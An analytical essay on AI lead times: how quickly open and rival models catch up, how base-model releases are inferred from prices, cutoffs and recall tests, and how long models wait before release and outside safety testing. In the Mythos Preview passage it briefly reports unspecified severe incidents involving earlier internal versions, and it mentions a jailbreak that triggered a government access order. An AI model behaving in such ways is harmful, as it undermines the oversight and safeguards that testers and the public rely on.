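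DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a rival catching up quickly, but estimates of how quickly differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a closed model first reached each new open-weight model's score. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed one only through its owner's service.) On the index Raschka uses, R1 matched o1-preview, which put it 130 days behind at release. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own reasoning tests and found R1 12.1 points short on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 on 28 May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, by which time OpenAI had released o3.

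| What counts as catching up | Model | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases a comparable reasoning model | R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic releases its first reasoning model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 5.4 months |
| Google reaches the frontier, in Nesov's judgement | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 6.4 months |
| DeepSeek closes the initial gap on SemiAnalysis's tests | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 | 8.5 months |
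| Google scores above GPT-5 on the ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 14.2 months |
| Anthropic draws level with GPT-5 on the ECI | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 14.4 months |

Anthropic needed 5.4 months to copy the method and 14.4 months to draw level with the company that introduced it. Drawing level takes longer because the leader keeps improving. Suppose a follower is 7 ECI points behind and gains 21 points a year, while the leader gains 14. The follower reaches the leader's present score in 7/21 of a year, or four months, but needs 7/(21 − 14) years, or one year, to draw level. If both improve at the same speed, the follower can match each of the leader's models a few months late but never catches up.

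The time to first replication is the better guide to how long it takes to build a known kind of model. The time to parity also depends on how fast the leader improves its models, so it suits questions about competition, such as when customers will have a second supplier of equal quality.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models provide a longer record of catching up, because they have trailed the best closed models for years. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it finds the most recent date when the best closed model was no better than that day's best open model. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the models' index scores. The open model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher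 in at least 5% of these recalculations.

That test is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap for 2026 grew from four months to six. The longer figure fits the scores better, because open models trailed by 8 points on average, and the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that much at 14 points a year.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. A 2026 study posted on LessWrong covered 17 benchmarks, with score thresholds usually five percentage points apart. It measured how long open models took to cross each threshold after a closed model first did. The gap was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models may train more closely to the public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. Some of the difference could also come from faulty setups at the outside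 companies that host open models for private testing, which would lower those models' scores.

The gap is also fairly large in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and on simulated attacks across a whole network it matched one released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6–10 months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged GLM-5.3 to be the same kind of model as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than five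 months earlier.

Estimates of how long rivals take to catch up can vary fivefold, even for a single model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and scaling01 measured its distance from the American frontier in several ways. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the other two indexes in the table.

| Index | Method | Gap for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest American models above and below | 1.2–1.6 months |
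| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fitted trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to reach the score (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| ECI, preliminary score | Nearest American models above and below | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, preliminary score | Fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |

Scaling01 prefers the ECI because it adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, while more than half the weight of the Intelligence Index goes to agent tasks and short programming problems. Kimi K3 was strong at programming and weak on FrontierMath, so an index weighted towards programming makes it look closer to the frontier.

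The result also depends on the day of measurement. Moonshot offered its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. By Raschka's count, its score equalled that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score on 1 September. The gap was 52 days when customers could first use the model, 64 days when they could download it, and 93 days when Raschka published his figures on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an average over all days, like Epoch AI's, will exceed the gap at release by about half the time between open releases. For example, with a 64-day gap at release and a new open leader every 100 days, the average would be 64 + 50 = 114 days.

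Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

### A gap that closes and reopens

Cloutier and colleagues think a single long trend hides the real pattern, in which a leading company discovers something and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up, until the next discovery. They divide the history into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. In the first era, open models matched GPT-3.5 when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to the updated R1. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each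 era.

Three eras are weak evidence for a rule, and the choice of models and tests was partly a matter of taste. Each era's closing time measures how long rivals took to match the era's first model. That time can shrink even if rivals remain as far behind the newest model as before, or fall further behind. This would help explain why the LessWrong study found that the gap was narrowest around R1's release and has been wider ever since.

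The leaders also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues give the average time between frontier releases as 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up time in each era by that average gives 2.8 releases for the first, 2.2 for the second, and 2.9 to 3.6 for the third. Open developers now catch up in far fewer months, but they still take about as long as the leaders need to release two to four models.

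For this reason, it is risky to extrapolate a shrinking gap to zero. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured the gap in much the same way as Raschka. In *Prediction*, he forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on that date.

### Why followers can be faster than the first developer

The first developer of a method spends time on ideas that fail, without knowing whether any will succeed. Rivals that follow know the goal is reachable, so they can commit people and chips at once. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had done it. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited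 public information. Rivals also learn from researchers who change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, and from papers, which reveal part of what worked.

Distillation lets a follower train its own model on the outputs of a finished one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the outputs of its larger R1, and the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark where R1 scored 97.3%. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough for distillation, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, although distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks.

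Outsiders don't know how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies tightened their defences against it in 2026, and for more than two months no Chinese company released a flagship model. Some observers took this gap as proof of dependence. The Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) called Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample, since Moonshot improved its model while the defences were in place. But some distillation may have got past the defences, and Moonshot could have used outputs it had gathered earlier, so one release doesn't settle the question.

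Having several routes to the same result makes the average wait shorter than it would be by the fastest route alone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how soon an outside group obtains a substitute for a withheld AI model, whether by its own development, theft, distillation or a rival's release. The group needs only one route to succeed. If each route has a constant monthly rate of success, independent of the others, the rates can be added. Suppose independent development takes 24 months on average, distillation 12 months, and learning from another company's release also 12. The combined rate is 1/24 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/24 per month, so the average wait is 4.8 months.

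Having less compute, by contrast, lengthens the time a follower needs to catch up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A follower with few chips runs fewer experiments and trains smaller models. Epoch AI points out that even a company that fully understood a new model on release day might still need, say, three months to train its own. DeepSeek could release R1 so quickly partly because it was finishing a suitable base model anyway.

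Release lags also distort the public gap between rivals. If the leader releases its model four months after finishing it and the follower waits only one month, a four-month gap between releases means the models were finished seven months apart. The follower's own work may have taken only three months, if it began when the leader's model became public.

Catch-up time can be far shorter than the first developer's lead time. If the rumours of a prototype in November 2023 are right, OpenAI took at least ten months to develop o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. An outsider who used DeepSeek's time to estimate OpenAI's would have underestimated it by more than half.

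## Dating hidden steps from prices, knowledge cutoffs and other clues

DeepSeek disclosed that it had built R1 on an existing base model, so outsiders know that the 130 days covered only post-training. OpenAI's version numbers don't show which releases have a new base model. GPT-5.5 has one, while GPT-5.1 is probably an old base model with more post-training.

An average lead time is misleading if it combines releases that have a new base model with releases that only add post-training to an old one. Suppose a new base model takes ten months from start to release, and another round of post-training takes three. A company that releases two new base models and three further rounds of post-training has an average lead time of (2 × 10 + 3 × 3)/5 = 5.8 months, which is not close to the lead time for either kind of release. If only one of the next five releases has a new base model, the average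 falls to 4.4 months, even though no step has become faster.

Developers can also continue training an existing base model on newer or better-chosen text, which is called mid-training. This can move the knowledge cutoff by many months without training a new model from scratch. Some people call the result a new base model and others don't, which explains part of the disagreement about OpenAI's models.

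### Price and context length

A larger model needs more computation per token, so a higher price may indicate a larger base model. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice GPT-5.4's prices. More post-training does not normally change a model's size, so a doubling is fair evidence of a new base model.

Companies also set prices for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists three prices for the same model: the standard price, half that for jobs that can wait, and two and a half times that for priority service. Prices can also change while a model keeps its name. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, three weeks after its public release, according to a notice on the website Tabbit (2026). A fair comparison uses standard prices on release day.

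Speed is a less useful clue because improvements in how a model is served can hide an increase in its size. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 produces tokens as quickly as GPT-5.4 despite being more capable. Its engineers had redesigned how they serve the model, and one change to how they divided work among chips raised the speed by more than 20%.

The context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It rose from 400,000 tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex to 1,050,000 in GPT-5.4, while the stated knowledge cutoff stayed the same. A longer context doesn't imply new pretraining, because developers can lengthen it by training an existing model on long documents. A longer context takes more memory per customer, which may be why GPT-5.4 cost more than its predecessor. The advertised length is also partly a product decision. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 with a context of a million tokens through its API,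 but 400,000 in Codex, its programming tool.

### Knowledge cutoffs

Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, thought the new model's knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025 was significant because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had a cutoff of 30 September 2024. The eleven-month jump means OpenAI trained on newer text, but it could have done this through mid-training.

Some of a model's training must have taken place after its knowledge cutoff, because a model cannot learn from text that nobody has written yet. The cutoff does not establish when training started, since developers can begin with older text and add newer text along the way.

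Two models with the same knowledge cutoff may have different base models. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) lists a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, though the latter two belong to a class above Opus. Anthropic may have used the same collection of text for both classes.

Stated cutoffs can also be misleading. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, who found that a model's claimed cutoff often doesn't match its knowledge. Asking the model is even less reliable. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reported that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and named GPT-4o as the latest OpenAI model it knew. The customer suspected that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model, because two separate tests had agreed. But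 the tests were not independent, since a model that misidentifies itself in one test will probably do so in another. Training text about older models, or written by them, could have caused the error.

It is better to test a model on dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) does this systematically, using questions about recent news to find when a model's training data actually end.

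### Asking models about deaths

LessWrong users ran a similar test to find out which models share a base model. They asked various models about people's deaths from each month over several years, then plotted the share of correct answers by month. Deaths work well for this because they occur every month and have exact dates. If two models share a base model, they should do well and badly on the same months, even if one has had far more post-training.

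The accuracy curves seldom drop sharply at the cutoff. People keep writing about a death for years, so a training set contains little about the most recent deaths, and accuracy declines over several months.

Matching curves are stronger evidence than different ones. Unrelated models are unlikely to share the same dips by chance, though two base models trained on the same text might. Differences have more possible causes. A model trained to respond "I don't know" when unsure will answer fewer questions. Another may have been trained on reports of a death in 2025 but still answer that the person is alive, because it treats 2024 as the current year. Gemini 3 Pro made a similar error when it answered that the year could not be 2026 and treated events from that year as fiction.

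### Chip memory and leaks

To answer quickly, a model has to fit into the memory of a group of closely linked chips. According to Nesov, OpenAI designed GPT-4o for servers with eight chips and 640 GB of memory. If each parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) takes one byte, such a server can hold at most 640 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because every conversation also needs memory. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips have about 1,400 GB. An NVL72 rack, which links 72 chips, has roughly 12,600 GB at the same amount per chip.

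The arrival date of these machines suggests when a company could first sell a larger model widely. It doesn't date the training, because the company may have trained the model earlier and waited for the machines. The company could also spread a large model across several servers and accept slower answers.

Leaks can reveal the names and dates of unreleased projects, but may not show which released models those projects led to. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 2 December 2025 that OpenAI was working on its pretraining problems through projects called Shallotpeat and Garlic. One LessWrong commenter matched Shallotpeat with GPT-5.2, which came out nine days later, and Garlic with GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Nesov thought Shallotpeat and Garlic might both be large trial models for GPT-5.5, and that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 could be smaller models of the same design.

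Some leaks contradict each other. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a claim that Doug, a huge OpenAI model, was not GPT-6 (*OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, 2026). But Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026) lists Doug as GPT-6's internal name. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, also treats the two as different models, but it relies on the same anonymous X account as 凤凰网, so it adds no independent support. That account had also predicted that GPT-6 would come out in August, but OpenAI released it on 3 September.

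### Nesov's reading of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After GPT-5.5 came out, Nesov combined prices, cutoffs and context lengths to work out which releases had new base models.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, input / output | Stated cutoff | Context (tokens) | Cutoff to release | Nesov's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | $1.25 / $10 | 30 Sep 2024 | 400,000 | 408 days | Old base model, a lot of RLVR |
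| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 31 Aug 2025 | 400,000 | 102 days | Probably a new, larger base model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | $1.75 / $14 | 31 Aug 2025 | 400,000 | 158 days | Same base model, more RLVR |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | $2.50 / $15 | 31 Aug 2025 | 1,050,000 | 186 days | Very likely the same base model, a lot of RLVR |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | $5 / $30 | 1 Dec 2025 | 1,050,000 | 143 days | New, larger base model |

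He thought OpenAI deliberately gives a new base model just enough RLVR to beat the previous product slightly, then sells versions with more and more RLVR until the next base model is ready. Customers therefore see a series of small improvements. GPT-5.5's lead of only 2.2 ECI points over GPT-5.4 fits this account, which implies that a jump in test scores is a poor sign of new pretraining.

GPT-5.2 is the least certain part. Nesov's case relies partly on the later cutoff and a 40% higher price. He also argued that OpenAI might have had enough B200 chips by then to run a larger model, and that it would have wanted to test a new design before using it at full size in GPT-5.5. He added that OpenAI may have exhausted what RLVR could add to GPT-4o's base model, which he believed every flagship from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 used. He called each of these arguments weak on its own. Microsoft, which also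 sells OpenAI's models, described the GPT-5.2 series as "built on new architecture", but that could refer to several things.

Another participant on LessWrong argued that companies have financial reasons to replace base models often, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls perhaps tenfold a year. Suppose OpenAI spends $250 million a month on running GPT-5. A replacement that is 40% cheaper to run would save $100 million a month, which might pay for its training even if OpenAI sells it for only one month. On these assumptions, releasing a new base model every two to six months makes financial sense. If costs fall only threefold a year, though, a replacement released after three months, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, would save about 25%, or $63 million a month.

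Critics replied that much of the fall in cost comes from better post-training, which companies can also apply to an old base model. A new base model may also bring back faults that engineers had removed from the old one. The critics thought leading companies replace their base models less than twice a year, perhaps about once. At that rate, the two new base models in five months that Nesov proposed would be somewhat unusual.

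### Was only GPT-5.5 new?

One commenter objected that, according to leaks and the general view, OpenAI had kept training the GPT-4o family until GPT-5.5. The models were broadly alike, and some newer ones did worse on certain tasks, as one would expect after a lot of reinforcement learning on the same base. The Next Web, in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, took much the same view and named GPT-4.5 as the last new base model before it. (GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was a large base model that never became OpenAI's main product.)

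The plots of knowledge about deaths support Nesov on this point, though not conclusively. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all dip on deaths in late 2023 and do better on those in the first half of 2024. That pattern would make sense if OpenAI had taken GPT-4o's base model and added newer text through mid-training. GPT-5.2 has no such dip. It does worse than the others on deaths in 2022 and 2023, and very badly on deaths between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although its stated cutoff is later.

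A sceptic suggested that GPT-5.2 had simply learned to say "I don't know" more often, which would lower its accuracy without any change of base model. But when the person who had run the first version of the test plotted how often each model guessed, GPT-5.2 refused far less often than this explanation required. Still, the test only covers recall of obscure deaths, which can get worse without anyone at the company noticing or minding. The sceptic also doubted that GPT-5 came from GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was built to handle sound and images as well as text, and thought it more likely that GPT-5 came from GPT-4.1.

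GPT-5.4 answers questions about deaths in early 2025 unusually well, whereas GPT-5.3 does not, so OpenAI may have repeated the mid-training or pretrained the model again. Nesov thought this made little difference to his argument, because a refreshed model of the same size and design should benefit from RLVR in about the same way. But it matters a lot for estimating durations, because repeating the mid-training may take weeks, while a full pretraining run may take months.

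GPT-5.5 came out 710 days after GPT-4o. Estimates of how often OpenAI released a new base model over that period differ by a factor of three, depending on how many other base models one counts between the two.

| Base models counted | Average interval between releases |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 | 710 days |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 355 days |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 355 days |
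| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 237 days |

Releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 came about 40 days apart on average. Using that gap as the time between base models would underestimate it by a factor of roughly 6 to 18.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed a new base model only for GPT-5.5. Three weeks before the release, Kantrowitz asked Brockman about a coming model called Spud in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman said he thought of it "as a new base, as a new pretrain", and that it contained perhaps two years of research. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirms that Spud was GPT-5.5. Brockman very probably meant "new base" literally, because he had just explained that pretraining produces a new base model and that reinforcement learning comes afterwards. One LessWrong commenter found "I think of" suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI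 had instead applied an enormous amount of RLVR to an old base model. Brockman's statement also contradicts 凤凰网, which reported that even GPT-5.5 used GPT-4o's base model.

The history of GPT-5.2 is unconfirmed. SemiAnalysis traces o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series to base models from the GPT-4o period, but 华尔街见闻 notes that OpenAI has never confirmed this.

Nesov predicted that GPT-5.6 would use the same base model as GPT-5.5, but with more RLVR. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the training only in general terms, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists its size, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. The prediction is therefore hard to check, although someone could repeat the test on deaths with GPT-5.6.

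OpenAI was no more open about GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss internal details when asked if it was a new pretrain. He did say it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it was OpenAI's largest training run. A run of that size makes a new base model likely but doesn't prove there was one, because reinforcement learning can now use as much compute as pretraining.

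### How long post-training takes

Even when outsiders know that a product has a new base model, they don't know how much of its lead time went to pretraining and how much to post-training. In the discussion of GPT-5.5, one commenter argued that post-training had become faster. By late February 2026, Anthropic had an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released that month. The commenter took this as a sign that a new base model needed less time to get "up to speed" than it had a year before.

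Nesov answered that Anthropic could have pretrained Mythos Preview at any point in 2025. It could have begun RLVR when it did for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November, or shortly afterwards, once it had machines with enough memory for such a large model. Anthropic had a capable model by late February 2026, so the steps after pretraining could have taken anywhere from about two months, if pretraining ended in December, to about 13 months, if it ended in January 2025.

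Nesov's objection shows only that the commenter had no starting point for measuring post-training, not that post-training was slow. Showing that it had become faster would require knowing when pretraining ended for Mythos Preview and for a comparable model a year earlier.

The two stages can also overlap. DeepSeek trained several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then taught the final version of V4 to imitate them, instead of using reinforcement learning on that version directly. In this form of distillation, the new model generates answers and learns from how its teachers score each word. A company could prepare such teachers while pretraining is still running. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have used versions of GPT-5.4 to teach GPT-5.5. Nesov agreed that this would save time, but he expected worse results from smaller teachers than from RLVR on models as large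 as GPT-5.5. Either way, someone has to do the reinforcement learning, but it may not happen between the end of pretraining and the release.

For GPT-5.5, there is enough evidence for a rough range. Pretraining must have ended after the last date covered by its data and before the release:

data cutoff < end of pretraining < release

If the stated cutoff of 1 December 2025 applies to pretraining, OpenAI had at most 143 days for post-training, testing and preparation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that pretraining of Spud had finished, and the news had leaked by 24 March 2026, 30 days before the release. The work after pretraining therefore took between 30 and 143 days, or roughly one to five months.

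The true figure is probably well above 30 days. OpenAI says that before release it tested the model with outside experts, collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners and used an internal version to find a new proof in mathematics. Nesov thought fitting post-training and evaluation into a month would require unprecedented haste, so he suspected that pretraining had ended some time before the memo.

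The upper limit is less certain. The plot of deaths suggests that GPT-5.5's original training data stopped at the very end of 2024, and that no mid-training came much later. If so, pretraining could have ended as many as 478 days before release. However, OpenAI's stated cutoff is eleven months later. The test may miss recent text, since GPT-5.2 also performed badly on months that its official cutoff should cover.

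### Looking for the start

None of these dates shows when pretraining began. A release date shows only that pretraining had ended by then. If OpenAI had started GPT-5.5's pretraining three months earlier and run it more slowly, the price, knowledge cutoff and release date could all have been the same.

Dated evidence that work was already under way gives the latest date it could have started. On 12 March 2026, for instance, Altman said that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at its site in Abilene, Texas. Thompson, who quotes the remark, takes it to refer to GPT-6. If that is right, work on GPT-6 had begun at least 175 days before its release. But Altman may have meant GPT-5.5, whose pretraining OpenAI reported as finished less than two weeks later. In that case, the remark shows only that GPT-5.5 was in training 42 days before release.

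Setting an earliest possible start date requires something the work could not have begun without, such as a particular machine. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks. In July 2025 it announced that the first GB200 racks had begun to arrive at Abilene in June. If OpenAI ran all of the pretraining on racks at that site, the run began no earlier than June 2025, at most 326 days before release. But Nesov thought that OpenAI could have pretrained the model on older chips in 2025 and used the new racks for RLVR, in which case this limit would not apply. A published start date, a training log or a record of which chips each stage used would settle the matter.

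Even an exact start date for the run would not give the full lead time. Brockman's two years of research began in about April 2024, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o. The work on GPT-5.5 took two years if that research counts, and possibly less than eleven months if it doesn't.

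## The wait between a finished model and its release

The 30 to 143 days between the end of GPT-5.5's pretraining and its release included post-training and testing. The release lag starts when the model is finished, so it covers only the last part of this period.

Companies finish a model in stages. Pretraining ends, employees start using an early version, outside testers get a copy, and engineers often keep adjusting the model until shortly before launch. Companies rarely publish the date the released version stopped changing, so outsiders have to measure the wait from one of the earlier events. This gives an upper limit on how long the final version waited. If the event is the first internal use or the first outside test, it also gives a lower limit on how long a usable version had existed before release.

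### Cases with two known dates

| Model | Event counted as the finish | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | OpenAI announces it, 14 February 2019 | Anyone can download it, 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI publishes the paper, May 2020 | Access without a waiting list, 18 November 2021 | About 18 months |
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ends, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.4–7.4 months |
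| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, some time in early 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 2–5 months |
| o3 | OpenAI demonstrates it, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners only, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining reported finished by 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days |

OpenAI spent some of the seven months before GPT-4's release on post-training, so the finished model waited less than seven months. The end date is also debatable, because ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 from 14 March 2023, but OpenAI did not open it to all paying developers until 6 July, more than ten months after pretraining ended. GPT-3's 18 months depend even more on the choice of end date, because OpenAI was admitting customers from a waiting list for most of that period. The o3 that OpenAI released appears to differ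 from the one it demonstrated, so the 117 days between the demonstration and the release include further work.

The entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rests on a single remark by Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet's training had taken place 9–12 months earlier. By then Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024, about seven months before the remark, and an improved one in October, about three months before it. A LessWrong commenter worked through the possible combinations of training and release dates.

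| Version Amodei meant | Wait if training was 9 months earlier | Wait if training was 12 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 9 − 7 = 2 months | 12 − 7 = 5 months |
| October 2024 | 9 − 3 = 6 months | 12 − 3 = 9 months |

Amodei gave a range three months wide, but the possible waits run from two to nine months because two releases had the same name. The word "training" is also ambiguous. If he meant only pretraining, the wait includes post-training, as it does for GPT-4. If he meant all of the training, the wait is close to a true release lag. The June figures are more useful because the October version may have been the June model with more post-training. In that case, Anthropic had been selling a model from the same pretraining since June.

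### Was the June release the same model as Mythos Preview?

Anthropic gave its employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Before that, the model had to pass a new 24-hour review for signs of harmful behaviour, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to a limited group of companies that defend important software, under the name Project Glasswing. By the time Anthropic assessed the model's risks, its staff were using it heavily for programming and generating data.

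The partners received a later version than the one from February. IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved". The wait between finishing the final version and releasing it to partners was therefore less than 42 days.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, was a different model from Mythos Preview, so the 105 days to its release don't measure Mythos Preview's wait. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model in a class above Opus, and the June models as its successors. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade at less than half the price, "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Fable 5 and Mythos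 5 two configurations of "a new large language model". They have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards.

Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so it has no public release lag. Fable 5 has one, but its length is uncertain. Anthropic reports extensive internal use before the release and weeks of outside testing, which suggests a lag of at least a few weeks. The 105 days are still a useful measure of how long the public waited for a model about as capable as the one Anthropic's staff had in February.

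On 12 June, three days after customers got Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government did not explain its security concern in detail in the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, and it said other public models could find them too.

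On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to regain access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5 was first released and 62 days after Fable 5 came back. The first release is the better starting date for estimating engineering time, because Fable 5 was ready by then.

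### Outside testing

Safety testing is the most visible reason for a wait. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside testers had with each model. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list and Chen spot-checked it, but most entries quote a system card or a tester's report. In the table below, the dates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's system cards, and those for the three Claude 4 models come from Anthropic's. METR reported the others, including the Mythos 5.2 date, which comes from METR's summary of that model's tests.

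| Model | First known outside access | Release | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Various experts, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 70 |
| o1-preview | METR, 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | METR, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
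| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, by 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | At least 47 |

The median is about two and a half weeks. Testers often had less time than the table suggests, since access can end well before launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 for eight days and finished two weeks before the release. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Sources can also differ on how long a test lasted. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR gives three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI counted working days.

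Testing did not necessarily cause the wait. OpenAI gave testers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training, so the ten weeks before its launch overlapped with the model's development. In other cases, the launch date seems to have determined how long testing could last. Anthropic described its arrangement with testers of Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". It released Opus 4.6 without a formal verdict from Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, which would have needed too long to design the necessary experiments.

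If testing set the schedule, waits would probably be longer. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four calendar weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and worked on it for three. The listed tester had each of the three Claude 4 models in the table for less than two weeks before launch.

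### Serving costs, commercial timing and misuse

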